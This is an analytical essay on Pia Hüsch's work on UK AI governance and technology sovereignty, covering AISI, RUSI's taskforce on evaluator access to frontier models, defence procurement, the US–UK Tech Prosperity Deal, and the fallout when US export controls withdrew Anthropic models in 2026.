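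The forecast for Britain was accurate. In February 2025, the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. For Hüsch this was a mixed result, because the institute moved closer to national security, which she had found missing from the plan, but away from bias and discrimination, which came first on her 2023 list of neglected risks.

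That same month, Britain followed the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, as Critch and Luke recount in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*. This was an early setback for the international partnerships Hüsch had asked ministers not to forget.

She was right about the direction of American policy but too pessimistic about the US institute. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that in March 2025 the institute's parent agency told partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. But the institute survived under a new name, and Hurel and colleagues write that it still evaluates models under a narrower national security mandate.

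Britain retreated furthest on legislation. In March 2025 Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the science committee, warned that the government risked abandoning a law on mandatory safety testing, perhaps to stay closer to Washington (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). By December the government had still not proposed a bill, according to Parker.

On 20 May 2026, an MP asked what ministers were doing to ensure that AI was developed responsibly. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, Kanishka Narayan, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cited AISI, "robust regulation at the point of use" and a wider industry of companies that check AI systems. The approach to legislation had changed little since 2023, despite a change of government. There was still no law compelling companies to submit their models to AISI, so it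 relied on the kind of voluntary cooperation that Hüsch had warned MPs about.

### The taskforce on access to frontier AI

Private evaluators have the same difficulty. They cannot examine a closed model, whose inner workings the developer keeps secret, unless the developer gives them access. More access allows better tests, but also gives a thief or a foreign intelligence service more ways to steal or tamper with the model. RUSI set up its Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce to work out how evaluators could get useful access safely. According to RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*, the members included Hüsch and people from AI developers, evaluation organisations and security companies.

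The taskforce held three workshops between October and December 2025. Its report, which Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026, draws on discussions with 39 experts. They roughly rate how severe risks such as theft, manipulation and accidental exposure are for each of six types of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its internal parts or training data. They also propose safeguards, such as access that expires after a set time, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for them. They did not consider testing by government regulators, so the report does not address whether companies should have to submit to it.

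Google sponsored the project and had staff on the taskforce. This is slightly at odds with Hüsch's 2023 warning about the influence of big technology companies, although a group studying access could hardly leave out the companies that grant it. The report carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's. Hüsch is not one of the report's authors. They thank her along with the other participants, but no public record shows what she contributed or whether she agreed with the recommendations.

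## Can the UK gain security from technology that others own?

In their October 2025 paper, Hüsch and Buckley note that Britain depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, satellite launches, telecoms equipment and critical minerals. The paper is Hüsch's longest treatment of whether such a country can still use new technology to make itself safer. Broadly, she thinks it can, provided it concentrates on a few fields and understands the drawbacks of relying on others for the rest. She has developed parts of the argument in shorter pieces on defence procurement and American investment in British AI.

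### How Hüsch and Buckley studied the question

In a twelve-month project, Hüsch and Buckley reviewed published material, then interviewed 57 people anonymously: 30 from the public sector, 14 from academia, 10 from the private sector and 3 from think tanks and civil society. They also held a roundtable with companies and investors in December 2024. They focused mainly on how the "national security community" deals with everyone else who develops technology. By that term they mean the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office and the National Crime Agency. They used only unclassified material.

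The sample provides better evidence on coordination and secrecy than on why companies leave Britain. Officials know how well departments coordinate, and several criticised their own side, which makes the findings on secrecy credible. Some interviewees also introduced the researchers to colleagues in non-public roles. That may be the only practical way to reach such people, but it tends to select people who already know and agree with one another.

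The government paid for the research, and officials commented on drafts and recommendations. Hüsch and Buckley still criticised the government freely, but many of their recommendations would give the security agencies more influence or money.

### An aim that nobody has defined

Since at least 2021, British governments have said they want "strategic advantage" from science and technology, roughly a lead that serves both security and prosperity. Hüsch and Buckley found no agreed definition. The research institute RAND had proposed that a country has strategic advantage if it is more likely than others to achieve its objectives in a contest, crisis or conflict. But that definition only helps if the government says what its objectives are, and Hüsch and Buckley could not tell whether ministers wanted Britain to lead in research, in selling products or in putting technology to use. These are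 different goals, since a country can have excellent quantum laboratories while its armed forces buy their quantum sensors abroad.

Labour has talked more about economic growth, but companies at the roundtable pointed out that growth and security can conflict, because export restrictions on a technology the state wants to control for security reasons reduce the number of possible customers.

Hüsch and Buckley want new strategies that name particular uses of a technology, say which department is responsible, and state which fields are not priorities, as the Netherlands already does. They also want Britain to stop thinking of itself as a technology superpower and become a medium-sized partner that matters in some fields. This is the best argument in the paper, but they don't quite follow it. They make more than forty recommendations and never name a technology that Britain should give up. They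 could hardly have settled on a final list without classified information, but they could have suggested candidates.

Most interviewees were pessimistic about Britain's position relative to China. A few rejected the idea of a race, including an academic who called it a "nationalistic argument that misunderstands how science works". Hüsch and Buckley could not establish why some interviewees were more confident than others, but suggest that political views or access to secrets might have played a part. The interviews are therefore much better evidence of what insiders believe than of Britain's actual position.

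### Secrecy and the universities

Many interviewees thought the security agencies used classification as an excuse not to deal with outsiders. One member of the community said, "we need to get over ourselves". The government body that coordinated this work across departments closed in January 2025, and when Hüsch and Buckley wrote, it was unclear who would take over its tasks.

Their most practical remedy is wider use of "problem books", in which an agency describes a technical problem without the sensitive details. It might ask for a way to pick out one voice in a noisy recording, without saying whose voice or why. Academics and small companies can then work on the problem without security clearance.

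Universities are one of the UK's main assets. With 0.9 per cent of the world's population, the UK produces over 16 per cent of the most cited tenth of research publications. But its universities also depend on money from abroad. Fees from international students rose from 5 per cent of university income in the 1990s to 23 per cent in 2023.

Academics and security officials disagreed about working with researchers from countries such as China. Officials feared the theft of early research with military uses. One academic replied that anything stolen from a British laboratory would be published within a year anyway. Hüsch and Buckley thought that the two groups understood each other poorly, and that academics cannot weigh risks nobody has explained to them. Interviewees found the government team that advises universities on risky collaborations valuable but small and hard to contact, and Hüsch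 and Buckley recommended enlarging it.

### Money to grow, and the state as first customer

Nearly all interviewees agreed that the "valley of death", the period in which a start-up has a prototype but no finished product to sell, is a problem. Research grants pay for the early work, but many companies run out of money before they have sales to fund the rest. Britain has plenty of start-ups but too few investors able to fund them through this period, so the successful ones often move abroad or sell themselves to foreign buyers. Google, for example, bought the AI company DeepMind for £400 million in 2014.

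Most interviewees also thought Britain needs foreign investment to keep its companies at home. Hüsch and Buckley therefore want more "trusted capital", meaning foreign money that does not itself create a security risk. They admit that more research is needed on what counts as trusted and where to find it. This gap is serious because their plan for growing companies that work on security depends heavily on such money.

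They are more specific about the government's role as first customer. If an intelligence agency buys an early version of a product, the company gets income and a demanding user, and private investors see evidence of demand. Interviewees praised two public bodies that work this way, the National Security Strategic Investment Fund and the Defence and Security Accelerator, although some complained that the fund made many small investments and too few "large bets". Big companies were less convinced that the government could help them in this way.

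Hüsch and Buckley recommend expanding such funds and paying companies when they reach agreed milestones, as an American programme for small businesses does. The government had by then added £330 million to the investment fund. However, public money cannot replace a market, and participants cited projects to clear debris from space as an example of funding without customers. They were much happier with quantum technology, which has had steady support across several elections.

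Other recommendations include maintaining Britain's work on AI safety even if American policy changes, giving civil servants a share in the ownership of inventions they patent, and covering skilled workers' immediate families under their visas.

### What she asked of UK Defence Innovation

The Ministry of Defence launched UK Defence Innovation on 1 July 2025 to become a better customer. It has a ringfenced budget of £400 million a year and absorbs several older bodies, including the Defence and Security Accelerator, according to Wired-Gov's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025).

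Hüsch and her RUSI colleague Linus Terhorst assessed it that month in RUSI's *Same, Same but Different?*. They explained that a defence project can take five or six years from bid to delivery, so a start-up may go bankrupt before the first payment arrives. Officials have little reason to hurry, because the rules reward them for avoiding risk. The American equivalent, the Defense Innovation Unit, takes 120 days on average to award a prototype contract.

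Hüsch and Terhorst asked the new body to use its budget and position to press for looser procurement rules. They also wanted it to look beyond weapons to logistics and paperwork, where technology could help far more of the armed forces.

They were less sure about centralisation. A single organisation gives companies one place to go and sends investors a clearer signal, but separate teams can try different solutions, and one team's bad choice doesn't affect the others. They advised tolerating some waste inside the new organisation. This is sensible, but any ministry would find it hard to defend when auditors discover two teams paying for the same thing.

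A year later, Terhorst was still asking for faster procurement that accepted more risk. In *Private capital in UK defence* (2026), he concluded that government spending would remain the main driver of growth in the sector, but that better buying and clearer communication could attract more private investors.

### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Defence start-ups need millions of pounds, but AI infrastructure needs billions. In September 2025, during President Trump's second state visit, Britain and the United States announced a Tech Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy. American companies promised large investments in British data centres and computing at the same time. Hüsch and Sophie Williams-Dunning, a research analyst at RUSI, responded the following week in RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*. Their argument can be set out in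 four steps:

1. Britain cannot raise enough money at home for the AI infrastructure it wants.
2. American companies will therefore fund, design, build and operate much of it.
3. The interests of those companies, and of the politicians close to them, may differ from Britain's.
4. Some of this technology matters for national security, so depending on it is a security question as well as a commercial one.

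They called the investments a success because Britain could stay relevant in AI without relying on Chinese money, which they ruled out as an alternative. They did not oppose the deal, but they wanted the government to disclose the terms and discuss what it might have to give up on tax, AI safety and national resilience.

Whether Britain lacks the money depends on what it is trying to do. In a separate comment, *Pia Hüsch responds to UK AI infrastructure investments*, Hüsch wrote, "Without US funding, the UK cannot fulfil its own tech ambitions." That is probably true of the ambitions in the government's AI action plan. But a few weeks later she and Buckley advised Britain to narrow its ambitions, and a smaller programme would need less American money.

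The second step combines several kinds of dependence that carry different risks. Foreign investment is arguably the least worrying, since a company that has paid for a data centre in Hertfordshire cannot move it abroad. But the data centre's operator can change the terms or stop the service, and suppliers of chips and models can withhold future ones. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) supports Hüsch on this point. Even when Washington offers other countries "sovereign AI", the advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure still come from the United States or remain under American control.

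To show that interests can diverge, Hüsch and Williams-Dunning cited Elon Musk's boast that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned off Starlink, his satellite internet service. They added that Musk had admitted turning it off briefly in 2022. In 2023, however, Musk said that Starlink had not been active near Crimea and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. In both accounts, a foreign businessman decided whether Ukraine's army could use the service during the war.

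They put the investments at "over £30 billion", but the three they list add up to £38 billion: £22 billion from Microsoft, £11 billion from Nvidia and £5 billion from Google. Some of the money may be counted twice, since Microsoft is working with Nvidia. They also warn that American pressure could endanger a British "Digital Services Act" forecast to raise between £4.4 billion and £5.2 billion. Britain has no such act, and the Digital Services Act is an EU law on online platforms. They almost certainly meant Britain's Digital Services Tax, which takes 2 per cent of the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. Neither slip damages the argument, and the tax soon became more relevant to it.

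### Is access to the technology enough?

The best reply to Hüsch is that a medium-sized economy gains more from using the best technology than from owning it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* advises leaders to secure access to the most capable systems and build domestic strengths where these matter most, rather than try to own every model and data centre. A British model built mainly so that Britain could own it might cost billions and still be worse than one that a hospital or an army could rent, and inferior tools are also a security risk.

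Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* also treats dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable. It suggests that a country can manage this dependence by specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two powers, pooling its efforts with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries.

Hüsch accepts much of this. In *What Does It Take to Be an AI Leader?* (2025), she argued that useful technology need not be the most advanced, and that smaller countries may adopt it faster, giving Estonia's digital public services as an example. She also thought such countries could do well with smaller models and niche applications, and should try to make themselves indispensable to the global supply chain. But she wrote that adoption alone leaves a country "a consumer of AI technologies". She wants Britain to own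 something that others need because a consumer has little to bargain with.

So neither side thinks Britain should build everything itself. They differ mainly on how far it can rely on access to foreign-owned technology in a dispute. A choice of suppliers protects a customer if one company raises its prices or goes bankrupt, but it helps much less if all the suppliers are American and the dispute is with Washington.

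### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, newspapers reported that the United States had suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal because it was unhappy with the wider trade talks. Its complaints reportedly included the Digital Services Tax and British food standards. These reports support a concern Hüsch and Williams-Dunning had raised three months earlier, when they asked whether the investments would put British tax policy under pressure. The suspension does not show that the companies stopped building, because a pause between governments need not cancel a private investment.

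The second, more direct test came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode and reports that OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the US government's request. Hüsch and Buckley had cited the British government's 2025 memorandum with Anthropic as a sign of growing dependence on big technology companies. A memorandum is weak evidence of dependence, but the risk they had in mind was real, because customers that relied on the two models lost them for nineteen days after a US government decision.

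This weakens the view that access is enough, since access failed. But it does not show that Britain should have owned the data centres, because a British-owned data centre would have lost the same models. A tested substitute would have helped, perhaps an open model, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, however, which raises another security problem.

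Buying from a domestic company would not remove the risk either. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* notes that in February 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the American military faced losing an AI system that it used across its operations and could not adequately replace. techUK, which represents technology companies, argues that control depends less on where a system is hosted than on whether its user can independently check what it does. Its members may well sell such checks, but its point is good, because a ministry that cannot test a substitute will not know whether it can rely on it.

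The British government has started to spend money on the problem. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million, according to techUK, and ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* puts British investment in AI sovereignty at £2 billion. The £2 billion is about a fifteenth of what the American companies promised in September 2025. It could pay for expertise, testing and a few specialised companies, but could not replace the American infrastructure. Before a Lords debate in July 2026, the House of Lords Library noted calls for a more structured approach across government, similar to what Hüsch and Buckley had recommended. Hüsch does not appear to have published anything on the deal's suspension, the export controls or the new unit.

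Her colleague Joseph Jarnecki describes a more ambitious attempt in RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* (2026). In June 2026 the European Commission proposed four levels of protection for public sector cloud services. The lowest requires only that data stay in Europe, while the highest requires full European development and control. Each government would decide how sensitive its work is and choose the level to match.

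Jarnecki expected arguments about cost and whether armed forces would lose the best tools. Three non-European companies hold roughly 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, and the Commission's plan to triple data centre capacity would need about €200 billion, mostly from private investors. Britain could still borrow the idea of sorting its work by sensitivity without that expense. A ministry can rent an American model to summarise consultation responses because it could manage without one for nineteen days. For work it could not stop for that long, such as detecting attacks on its own networks, it would need a fallback that the US government could not withdraw.
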